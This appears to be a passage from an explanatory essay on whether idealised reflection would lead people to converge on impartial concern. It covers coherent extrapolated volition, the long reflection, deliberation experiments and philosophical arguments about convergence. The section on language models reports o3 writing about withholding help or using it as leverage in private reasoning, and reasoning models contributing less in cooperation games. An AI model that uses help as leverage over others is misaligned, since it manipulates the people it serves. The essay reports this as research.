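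Knowing more and thinking faster might not change a person's aims. The wish to be a better person is more likely to make those aims kinder. The extrapolation drops Fred's plan to kill Steve because Fred already wanted to be free of hatred. If someone has no wish to be kinder, the AI has no reason to extrapolate a kinder version of them, unless learning more, or growing up further among other people, would produce that wish.

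Yudkowsky therefore hopes the process will produce impartial concern instead of putting it in himself, and he wouldn't let the programmers put it in either. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the AI to respect, he expects he would get at least three wrong.

The AI would weigh how strong and settled people's wishes are, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and confused preference of 60%. It should also be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to make it do something, so it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake as a result, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, if our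 extrapolated selves cared about animals or distant strangers for reasons we would find hard to follow, the AI would be more likely to prohibit harming them than to transfer large amounts of wealth to them.

Yudkowsky revised these rules before he finished the essay. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace a flawed first version, and decided that the rules might belong in whatever system humanity chose later. The extrapolation is meant only as a starting point, used mainly to find out what kind of process people would want to replace it with. If extrapolated humanity didn't want to be extrapolated, the AI should shut down.

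Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the idea slightly differently. The AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The article also warns against trying this with the first advanced AI, because its makers would need to be extremely confident that they could give it such a complicated goal.

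### If people still disagree, or are still selfish

Both texts allow for disagreement. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense. In that case, the programmers could try a few other reasonable definitions of wanting, but they must not force an answer. If none worked, the project should fail visibly and safely. According to Arbital, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, if nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a rogue AI but people would never agree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the rogue AI and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

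A selfish majority is a harder problem, because selfish people can agree with one another. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20% of people would care about being kind even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by allowing it. They might also vote to stop counting the wishes of the 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to adjust the process to prevent it, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

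He does allow an off switch. A person he calls the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could start again from a different base, such as an idealised human being with an initial push towards altruism, but they should get about three attempts in total. Altruism becomes a premise only after the original proposal has failed.

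Arbital's proposal has a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead to. It then extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this version too, the AI shuts down. This protects the world from a selfish majority only if the contributors would be decent after reflection, because selfish contributors might approve the first version.

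A small minority could also do great damage, depending on how the AI settles disagreements. Nick Bostrom has suggested a model in which different moral views bargain like parties in a parliament, and one way to set it up is to ask what each side could expect if the AI chose a dictator at random. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger in this. Suppose that 99% of people would create a future worth 1 unit to everybody, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For an ordinary person, the expected value of choosing a dictator at random is

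$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01.$$

The 1% could therefore demand all of the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell, and ordinary people would do better to accept, even though the bargain would be worth nothing to them. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point. So even if nearly everyone were kind after reflection, that would not guarantee a good outcome.

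### Whose wishes count

Both texts count all living people and nobody else. Arbital includes babies, members of tribes who have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients who could be revived, but not the dead, animals or intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe.

One argument for leaving animals out of the extrapolation is that including them might be an irreversible mistake. An animal's extrapolated wishes might be very strange, such as a wish to rule over other animals that suffer. Another argument is that if animals deserve protection, people's extrapolated wishes can provide it. Even a small minority could secure that protection if it cared strongly and most people gained little from hurting animals.

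Arbital also gives a political reason for counting every living person equally. Living people can object to a project that ignores them, while animals and the dead can't, so equal weights for the living are an obvious arrangement for everyone to settle on. One commenter on the article replies that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who may be the people most able to block the project. Equal weights therefore aren't clearly the natural choice if the aim is to avoid conflict.

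Under this arrangement, the fate of everyone outside the group depends on how impartial its members become. Arbital acknowledges that people who want to protect animals would have to use some of their influence to do so, leaving less for their other aims. The same would presumably apply to anyone who wants to protect people not yet born, except where those people's future parents and relatives already care about them.

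### Indirect normativity and the long reflection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for any approach that gives an AI a process for working out what to value rather than a list of values. Coherent extrapolated volition is one example. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it use its superior intelligence to find out what that is. This version assumes that there are facts about what is right, but not that people agree. Bostrom suggests that if the AI concluded that there were no such facts, it could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut down.

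An AI that does what is right might be more impartial than people would like. If morality requires maximizing happiness, the AI might replace humanity with something that experiences happiness more efficiently. Bostrom therefore discusses a compromise in which the AI does what humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer, as long as that is morally permissible.

In the long reflection, real people do the thinking. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps many generations, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Ord hopes this would lead to the true answer, if there is one, or else to the answer people would converge on. If they never converged, he would look for the future that best reconciled the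 remaining views.

In a long reflection, the people reflecting would have ordinary minds and interests, and they would have to carry out whatever they decided, even if that meant giving up most of their society's wealth. An AI that follows extrapolated volition could act on conclusions that actual people find hard to live by.

The table shows what each proposal needs in order to work. "Built in" means that the proposal's definitions guarantee it.

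| Proposal | Reflection changes values | Values converge | Convergence is on impartial concern | People are moved to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Not needed | Not needed among real people | Not needed, as the observer's impartiality is built in | Not needed |
| Railton on a person's good | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Built in for the ideal self |
| Lewis | Not needed | Needed for values that everyone shares | Not needed | Built in under ideal conditions |
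| Smith (1994) | Needed, since people now disagree | Needed | Needed, roughly | Built in for rational people |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Needed for moral progress | Needed wherever the AI acts | Hoped for | Not needed, as the AI acts |
| An AI that does what is right | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, as the AI acts |
| Long reflection | Needed for moral progress | Hoped for | Hoped for | Needed |

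### Three people and a store of grain

Suppose the world contains three people, and reflection leaves their values unchanged. Ann is selfish, Ben is loyal to his village, and Chloe, who lives in the same village, is impartial. They have 120 sacks of grain in a store that a flood is about to destroy. A child who will be born outside the village next year will need the grain as much as they do.

| Who decides | Ann gets | Ben gets | Chloe gets | The child gets |
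|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Chloe | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One of the three, chosen at random (average) | 50 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Firth's observer would presumably approve of Chloe's division, and it would presumably be right on Railton's account of moral rightness, whatever Ann and Ben want. On Railton's account of a person's good, Ann does best if she gets everything. Lewis would find no division that all three value, though an equal one would be a value for people like Chloe. On Smith's 1994 theory, no division is desirable in itself, and none would be even if there were a million Chloes and one Ann.

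An AI following their coherent extrapolated volition would stop the flood, because all three want the grain to survive. It would have much less guidance on how to share the grain. If it did nothing further and Ann had the only key, she would keep all 120 sacks. Ben and Chloe would both object, and Yudkowsky's original rules give objections more weight, but Ann's strong wish would count as well. If the three bargained from the random choice in the last row, the child might get about ten sacks, a third of an equal share, and only because Chloe cares about the child.

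If morality is impartial in this way, an AI told to do what is right would choose Chloe's division, whatever the three of them thought. In a long reflection, they would keep talking and might settle on a compromise, and Ann would then have to unlock the store.

Arbital's safeguard would matter if most of the world were like Ann and people like Chloe had built the AI. Chloe's extrapolated self might reject the first result, and the AI would then leave out people who would ignore everyone else if they could. This would clearly exclude Ann. Ben would look after Chloe but let the child go hungry, and it's unclear whether he would be excluded too, because Arbital doesn't specify how many other people someone has to care about. If Ben stays in, the AI may still favour his village. If he is left out, the AI will be impartial because its designers excluded everyone who wasn't, not because of reflection.

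## Whether experiments on deliberation tell us about idealised reflection

The grain example assumed that reflection leaves people's values unchanged. Nobody can observe whether Ann would still be selfish after idealised reflection, so it's tempting to predict the answer from experiments on deliberation. A pessimist could argue like this:

1. In experiments, deliberation makes people less altruistic.
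2. Idealised reflection is the same process, carried much further.
3. Therefore, idealised reflection would make people less altruistic.

A pessimist might cite the 2012 time-pressure experiments to argue that reflection makes people less altruistic. An optimist could make the same kind of argument for the opposite conclusion, citing the people who took less for themselves when they had to write down a reason.

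### Which way deliberation pushes

Neither the optimist's nor the pessimist's version of the argument has a secure first premise. In the pooled experiments without emotion instructions, promoting intuition raises cooperation by only a point or two and has almost no average effect on giving. The cooperation result slightly favours the pessimist, but gifts to someone who can't respond are better evidence about altruism than cooperation is.

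The argument that idealised reflection would change nothing, because deliberation changes so little, depends just as much on the second premise, although its first premise is better.

Whether reflection makes people more or less altruistic may also depend on how much good a gift does. In *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023), 553 people could give up $1 so that someone else received between nothing and $10. They had 60 seconds for each decision and could change their choice as often as they liked in that time. For the decision that counted, the computer picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid people according to their choice at that moment. This gave them a reason to answer at once and to switch as soon as they changed their minds.

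In the dictator game, people became less generous over the minute if their dollar gave the other person 50 cents or nothing, and more generous if it gave $3 or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became less generous if it gave $2 or less, and clearly more generous at $5 and $10. If the recipient gets *X* dollars, the estimated change in the share of people who gave, in percentage points, was about

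$$-2.7 + 1.1X$$

in the dictator game and

$$-6.2 + 1.2X$$

in the prisoner's dilemma. The change is zero when *X* is about 2.5 in the first game and about 5.2 in the second. According to Kessler and colleagues, most researchers in this field have used payoffs like those of a prisoner's dilemma in which $1 becomes $2. Anyone who tested only that game would conclude that deliberation makes people selfish, while anyone who tested only gifts that became $10 would conclude the opposite.

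Dictators started with *X* + 1 dollars, so they were also richer when giving did more good, which might explain some of the pattern in that game. This difference in wealth can't explain the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone started with $1. The changes were small, and in any one decision roughly four in five people stuck to their first choice. But the experiment suggests that deliberation makes people pay more attention to what a gift achieves, which is a more specific premise than the pessimist's or the optimist's.

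### How idealised reflection differs from a minute of thought

Even a clear effect in one direction would not be enough without the second premise. Most of the experiments compare a few seconds of thought with slightly more, and the effect can't keep growing at a constant rate. If every extra 15 seconds lowered contributions by one percentage point, someone who began by giving half of her money would give nothing after twelve and a half minutes. Most adults have spent longer than that thinking about what they owe to others, and many still give. Kessler and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for longer deliberation, and cite a 2018 study by Andersen and colleagues in which having a day to think had no effect on generosity.

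Short experiments could miss slow changes in either direction, or even get the direction of the overall effect wrong. A person may notice within seconds that nobody will find out what she does, and ask only weeks later why that should matter. Short experiments would then overstate how selfish reflection makes people. They would overstate how generous it makes people if she saw at once how much good $10 could do, but became less willing to give when she later realised that the same reasoning applies to most of her savings.

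Small stakes could also mislead in either direction. Someone deciding about 20 cents has little reason to keep it, whereas someone deciding about half her salary will think of her rent and her old age, so the experiments may miss a tendency for reflection to make people more selfish. They may also miss a tendency for it to make people more generous, because 20 cents does too little for the recipient to give people much to think about. Mrkva (2017), in *Giving, Fast and Slow*, supports the second possibility, finding that reflection increased charitable giving when giving was costly but not when it cost little. The much larger meta-analysis of giving found no sign that stakes mattered, but few experiments involve giving up enough to change how people live. This gap matters most for the long reflection, because people would have to act on their own conclusions.

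A bigger difference is what people are thinking about. If people in the experiments give less only because they notice that nobody will repay them, as the social heuristics hypothesis implies, the results make the pessimist's argument look stronger than it is. People can also make that discovery only once, so after the trader has realised that the tourist won't be back, another year of thinking about it won't make her any more selfish.

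The drift-diffusion model suggests what more deliberation of the same kind would do. In the earlier example, the woman whose evidence mildly favoured the selfish option chose it 62% of the time when she had no initial lean. If the thresholds were 10 units apart instead of 2, so that she gathered much more evidence before choosing, she would choose it 92% of the time. A man whose evidence favoured the generous option equally strongly would go from choosing the selfish option 38% of the time to 8%. Their average would stay at 50%, but the chance that they chose differently from each other would rise from 53% to 86%. Both would act more reliably on the values they already had, without having reconsidered them.

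Participants in experiments also make many mistakes, which idealised reflection excludes by definition. Suppose 20% of the people in a public goods game give everything because they wrongly think this earns them the most. If a little thought corrects half of them and they then keep everything, the average contribution falls by 10 percentage points, although nobody cares any less about the others. Correcting such mistakes biases the evidence towards the pessimist's view that reflection makes people less altruistic, while mistakes that persist can hide an effect in either direction.

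Kessler and colleagues tested for confusion by having some participants move money between two of their own accounts, so generosity played no part. They concluded that people in the main experiment had changed their preferences rather than just corrected early mistakes.

Finally, participants in most of the experiments think alone. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people would have developed further together, and a long reflection would involve much public argument. Other people can challenge excuses that a person would accept from herself, so experiments on individuals may underestimate how generous reflection makes people. But discussion can also strengthen loyalty to a group, as it did in the experiments where it led people to give up more money, but only for their own side.

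In political science, *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines "full-consideration" attitudes as those people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to what idealised reflection would produce. Many people hope that group discussion brings attitudes closer to these. Critics think it may instead make everyone's views more alike, push a group towards whichever extreme it already favoured, or let socially advantaged members pull the rest towards their own views. If the critics are right, a group could appear to converge when its members had merely conformed. Discussion could also make a generous group more generous and a selfish group more selfish, so the result would depend on who took part.

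### Whether reflection changes philosophical judgements

Some experiments come closer to idealised reflection because they ask people a philosophical question instead of how much money they will give up. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments in which more than 1,800 people judged four well-known cases. In one case, Wanda looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and participants decide whether she knows the time. Most philosophers think she doesn't. In most of the experiments, some people had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, some were promised double pay for the right answer, some expected to have to explain their answer, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. A control group did none of these things.

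The techniques made almost no difference. In 18 comparisons with a control group, Kneer and colleagues found only two signs of an effect, and only one was statistically significant on its own. People promised double pay were more likely to think that Wanda knew the time, so they moved away from the philosophers' answer.

This is some evidence that thinking a little harder wouldn't lead ordinary people to agree with philosophers. It's weaker evidence about altruism, because none of the four cases involved a moral question. The participants may also have reflected little more than usual, since Isler and Yilmaz found that waiting doesn't improve reasoning and that paying people or asking for reasons helps only a little. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only "thin" reflection, which requires attention and effort. Idealised reflection would presumably be what they call "thick"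 reflection, such as a Socratic dialogue in which someone varies the examples and draws out their implications.

*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) tests whether a somewhat thicker kind of reflection changes a pattern that Kneer and colleagues had also studied. People are more likely to think that someone knew about a side effect if it was harmful than if it was helpful. In one experiment the researchers showed participants both versions of a case at once, and in another they explained the pattern to them. They present their results as a challenge to the view that the pattern is simply a mistake.

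Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, studied the moral judgements of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some of the participants had spent years thinking about such questions. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They also rated either pushing someone into its path or dropping them into it with a lever. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and then made them wait 15 seconds. This group took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case.

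The order of the cases affected people's judgements. They rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they saw it second. Philosophers were just as susceptible as other academics, and reflection didn't reduce the effect. It didn't appear smaller among ethics specialists, or among philosophers who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand.

Wording mattered even more in a choice between a safe rescue programme and a risky one. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

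Reflection did change some verdicts. Among people told to reflect, 39% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who weren't. Those told to reflect also judged pushing and dropping more harshly. If deliberation made people more willing to harm one person to save several, we would expect them to judge these acts less harshly.

So careful thinkers can reach different answers by considering the same cases in a different order. If the same is true of arguments about whom to help, idealised reflection may not have a single outcome until someone specifies their order. Defining idealised reflection to exclude errors such as order effects doesn't settle whether an error-free person would rate diverting the boxcar at 3.2, 4.2 or something else.

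### Language models that reason before they choose

Researchers can also vary how much a language model reasons. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. OpenAI's o1, which is designed to reason before answering, contributed in 20%. The gap was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99% of games without extended thinking and 93% with it.

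Later studies don't show a consistent tendency towards selfishness. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated far more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) used tasks in which models gave up nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the one reasoning model it tested behaved no more like humans than comparable models did.

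These results aren't evidence about human values, because a model's reasoning depends on how its developers trained it. They still matter for value extrapolation, because an AI would have to work out what people would want. If it tends to reason towards individual payoffs, it might wrongly attribute that tendency to the people it is modelling.

### A better test

The experiments don't justify presuming that idealised reflection would make people either more altruistic or more selfish. Anyone who expects either result has to argue from the facts and arguments that people would consider, because the effects of a few extra seconds of deliberation don't settle the matter.

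A better test would give people months to think about what they value. Researchers could ask each adult in a random sample to divide $2,000 among themselves, their relatives, a local charity, distant strangers and farm animals, after checking that they understood the choice. The researchers would carry out the decisions of one participant in 50, chosen by lottery.

They would then assign everyone at random to one of three groups. People in the first would work alone for three hours a week for six months, reading arguments for and against helping each recipient and writing about them. The second group would read the same arguments but discuss them, with different partners each week so that they didn't become loyal to particular people. The third would spend the time on an unrelated subject. All three would get the same facts about what donations achieve, so that new information alone couldn't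 explain a difference between them.

Participants would divide the money again after a day, a week, a month and six months, and once more a year later. A small early change that kept growing in the same direction would support the premise that longer reflection continues the changes that shorter reflection begins, while one that stopped growing or reversed would count against it. The researchers should also present the arguments in a random order, to find out whether the order still affected people's decisions at the end. They could compare the spread of the decisions as well as the averages, to see whether people were moving closer together.

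The study wouldn't have to be enormous. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the earlier formula implies that detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups takes about 2,000 people. Researchers can reduce that number by taking each person's first decision into account. If the first and last decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, the required sample shrinks to

$$N' = (1-\rho^2)N.$$

With a correlation of 0.7, about 1,000 people would be enough for two groups, or 1,500 for three.

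The discussion group has a smaller-scale precedent. In *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020) studied whether deliberation increases support for policies that benefit the community but require some personal sacrifice. They used data from events at which random samples of people from seven areas of Texas spent a weekend discussing energy choices. But supporting a policy requires much less sacrifice than giving away one's own money, so the longer study should use real payments.

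The biggest practical problem would be dropout. People who kept attending for six months would probably be unusually interested in ethics, so comparing only them with the third group would repeat the mistake of excluding people who missed the deadline. The researchers would have to ask everyone for a final decision, including people who stopped coming after the first week.

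## Arguments for and against convergence on impartial values

Nobody has run a study of whether reflection leads people to converge on impartial values, but some philosophers think the arguments for impartial concern are so strong that careful thinkers would come to agree on it.

### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because people can't know beforehand where it will take them. His argument begins with people who have to get along with their neighbours:

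1. People who live in groups have to defend their conduct to one another.
2. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons that the whole group could accept.
3. From the point of view they share when they give such reasons, one member's interests count no more than another's.
4. Nothing about the group's boundary makes the interests of outsiders matter less.
5. Reasoning that began in self-interest therefore leads people to give equal weight to everyone's interests.

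Suppose a supplier cheats the trader from the earlier example. If the trader complains only that she has lost money, nobody else has a reason to take her side. If she says that traders shouldn't cheat the people they deal with, others may agree, but her rule also protects the tourist.

The first two steps fit the finding that people took less for themselves when they had to write down a reason. The third and fourth are weaker. An egoist can offer the universal rule that each person should look after herself. Henry Sidgwick recognised in the nineteenth century that nobody can refute such an egoist unless the egoist also claims that her own happiness is good from an impartial point of view. Someone loyal to a group can likewise say that every group should put its own members first, and many of Caviola's participants thought this about species. Consistency can even reduce a person's concern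 for others. Someone who notices that she helps the poor in her own town but ignores the poor abroad could become consistent by helping neither.

In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that evolution can explain away some of these attitudes. People who favoured themselves and their families left more descendants, so people would find partiality compelling whether or not it was justified. Evolution doesn't so easily explain the belief that a stranger's interests count equally, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this belief deserves more trust. But their reply helps to predict convergence only if people give up attitudes after learning where those attitudes came from, and a mother who learns why she evolved to love her children will probably still love them just as much.

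### Parfit's prediction and Street's eccentrics

Derek Parfit made the best-known prediction of convergence in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He had argued in 1984 that present disagreement is weak evidence about whether people will eventually agree, because few people had ever worked on non-religious ethics full time. He also thought the leading theories were closer than they look. One bases morality on the principles everyone could will, another on those nobody could reasonably reject, and a third on those that would make things go best. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three imply that the same acts are wrong, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain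 on different sides.

Even if Parfit was right, people would not have converged on fully impartial concern. He thought people often have enough reason to do what is impartially best, but also enough reason to do what is better for themselves or those close to them. Two people could agree with everything he wrote, and one could still spend her savings on her daughter while the other gave hers to strangers.

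The prediction is also hard to test, because a defender can blame any lasting disagreement on a distorting influence. Testing it would require listing the distortions in advance.

Sharon Street challenged the idea of convergence in 2009 with one of Parfit's own examples, a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street argued that such a man could know all the facts and reason without error, and still have no reason of his own to change. She said the same of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer.

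What the Tuesday example shows depends on its details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which argues for a different interpretation from the two Street considers, describes one in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily schedules an operation without anaesthetic for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, so he might want to change simply to end it. Caligula has no such motive, because he wants the same thing every day and the suffering falls on other people.

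If a coherent Caligula is possible, correcting someone's errors isn't always enough to make them impartial. This is a serious problem for Smith's 1994 theory, which required every possible rational being to converge. It is much weaker evidence against convergence among actual people, who share an evolutionary history and rarely resemble Caligula.

### The spread of liberal values

History might show more directly where people's values are heading. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that societies have been converging for centuries on moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery, which Aristotle defended and the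 Bible regulated.

Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain this shift in moral attitudes. Americans went from accepting segregation laws to finding them shocking within a few decades. Culture can change that quickly, but he thinks a purely cultural explanation leaves it a coincidence that, in most of the world, attitudes to slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage all moved in directions that fit together.

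His own explanation is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. This explanation doesn't require people to be good at finding these truths, because in each generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's mistakes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted toleration of other religions, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Reformers also tend to be writers, professors or leaders, so they have more influence than most people.

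These changes affected one another, which makes the coincidence seem smaller. Campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights borrowed each other's language, and countries copied or coerced their neighbours. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. Britain pressed other countries to abolish the slave trade. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing a war. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, which suggests that people who at first only conform to a norm may come to believe in it.

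Economic change also helped. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that people had known the moral case against slavery long before abolition, and that the campaign succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. Cofnas attributes the liberal trend partly to self-interest, since many people gain from liberal values, and partly to prosperity, which makes it easier to empathise with others. He argues that neither process reliably leads people to moral truths, and that convergence on liberalism is not by itself evidence for or against moral realism.

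Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years. Britain would hardly have paid that much out of economic or political self-interest alone, so moral conviction, whatever its source, seems to have been part of the motive.

But the trend is weaker evidence about impartial concern than about liberalism. Someone can believe that all people are moral equals and still leave everything to her children. Much of the trend also came from groups demanding better treatment for themselves. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, chickens can't organise or strike, and people who don't yet exist can't complain. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

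### How reflection could drive people apart

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely, even under favourable conditions, that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about.

They argue that today's agreement is shallow. Nearly everyone values health, for instance, but often because it helps them get other things they want. One person might think a good life consists of pleasure and another that it consists of getting what one wants, and both would support curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find almost worthless.

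People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot can't be far apart after ten metres, but if their paths differ by only 10 degrees, they will be about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

Whether longer reflection drives people apart depends on whether anything pulls them together. Suppose two people begin with the same view, and each one's view takes random steps along a line with a standard deviation of 1. After *n* steps, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2*n*), which is about 141 after 10,000 steps. Now suppose that good arguments also move each of them a fraction *k* of the way towards the same point at every step. The standard deviation of the gap then levels off at

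$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-(1-k)^2}}.$$

With a pull of 1% per step, this is about 10. So a weak pull is enough to keep people fairly close, however long they reflect. If Huemer is right about his reformers, they would provide such a pull. But if different people are pulled towards different points, longer reflection will make their disagreement stable instead of ending it.

People who learned what they would value after reflection might still not want to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see why their partner's interests deserved special weight. Most people would presumably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change their minds, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them after an afternoon. Coherent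 extrapolated volition avoids some of this problem, but only if people agree to let the AI act on their reflective wishes.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, everyone might converge on the same moral beliefs, but the truth could be very far from what people want. If moral beliefs always motivate people, some will avoid learning truths that would require them to make large sacrifices, much as many dictators chose not to see the other person's payoffs. If moral beliefs don't always motivate people, some will learn the truth and ignore it. This is easy to imagine because ethicists hold stricter moral views than other people but behave much like them.

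If realism is false, what is right for each person might instead depend on what she would want after reflecting in the way she prefers. Her conclusions would then probably motivate her, but there would be little reason to expect other people to reach the same ones. They might start with different intuitions and disagree about how much weight to give simplicity, which arguments to trust and how far to let reflection change them. If realism is true, agreement is more likely but motivation is less likely.

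This dilemma is a better reason to doubt complete agreement than to doubt convergence on impartial concern. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity would reach a future nearly as good as possible, and they think very few futures are that good. By that standard, even two people who become classical utilitarians haven't converged enough, because they might disagree about which experiences are best. But both would give equal weight to everyone's happiness, so they would have converged a great deal on impartiality. The essay also assumes that reflection is how people would find any moral truths that exist. If people learn moral truths mainly through experience or through living with others, more thinking might not help much.

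Another objection, from a commenter in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, is that it may be better to keep improving society than to aim for a narrow target that humanity will probably miss. Moorhouse accepts in the same thread that a future could be vastly better than today and still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. MacAskill has estimated the future's expected value, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, so the outcome could still be very good without full convergence.

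### When concern keeps widening

Reflection might also make people too impartial. Stuart Armstrong, who objects to coherent extrapolated volition, imagines a series of his own future selves, each of whom changes his values in a way that seems reasonable to him:

1. He wants to care more about other people.
2. He comes to care about all people equally and more about animals.
3. He sees no good reason to rank people above animals, so he cares equally about every sentient being.
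4. Sentience has no clear boundary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Life has no clear boundary either, so he includes everything worthwhile, such as art.
6. He decides that anything could be beautiful to someone, and values everything.
7. Animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he tries to destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain.

Armstrong says only that this could happen. He argues that a person may trust the self he wants to become, but not the self that this new self will want to become. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the original person would endorse any one step if he fully understood it, and that the steps are independent. The chance that he would endorse all seven steps is about 70%, and for 50 steps it is about 8%.

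The fourth step in the series is weak because rocks are clearly not sentient, even if the boundary of sentience is blurred. As one commenter notes, Armstrong also treats wanting to be more altruistic as a goal in itself. But someone whose concern rests on a specific reason, such as wanting to prevent pain, has no reason to extend it to rocks.

Giving the original person a veto over the result could let them reject a good argument because they dislike one of its conclusions. Another commenter imagines an eighteenth-century man who refuses to accept rights for black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women. A third suggestion is to have the original and final selves debate, and to accept the final values only if the original self is persuaded. But someone would then have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which may be as hard as the original problem.

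### Guarding convictions or leaving them open

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, distinguishes two ways of reflecting. Conservative reflectors protect some of their convictions and work out what follows from them, while open-minded reflectors try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Most people would fall between these, and Gloor thinks neither approach is best for everyone.

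This choice could determine whether someone becomes impartial. If Ben, in the grain example, treats his loyalty to his village as a conviction, reflection will make him better at helping the village, but if he leaves that loyalty open to question, he might end up agreeing with Chloe. He could reach either outcome without making a mistake in reasoning or getting a fact wrong.

An open-minded reflector still has to decide what to read first, whom to talk to, and whether to alter her mind with technology. Her conclusions may depend on these choices, so she might reach different values if she reflected a second time. Gloor also points out that an ideal setting for reflection could change people's values. If the rest of the world is on pause while she reflects, there are no poor people to help and no farms to close, so she may lose the sense of urgency that leads many people to become altruists.

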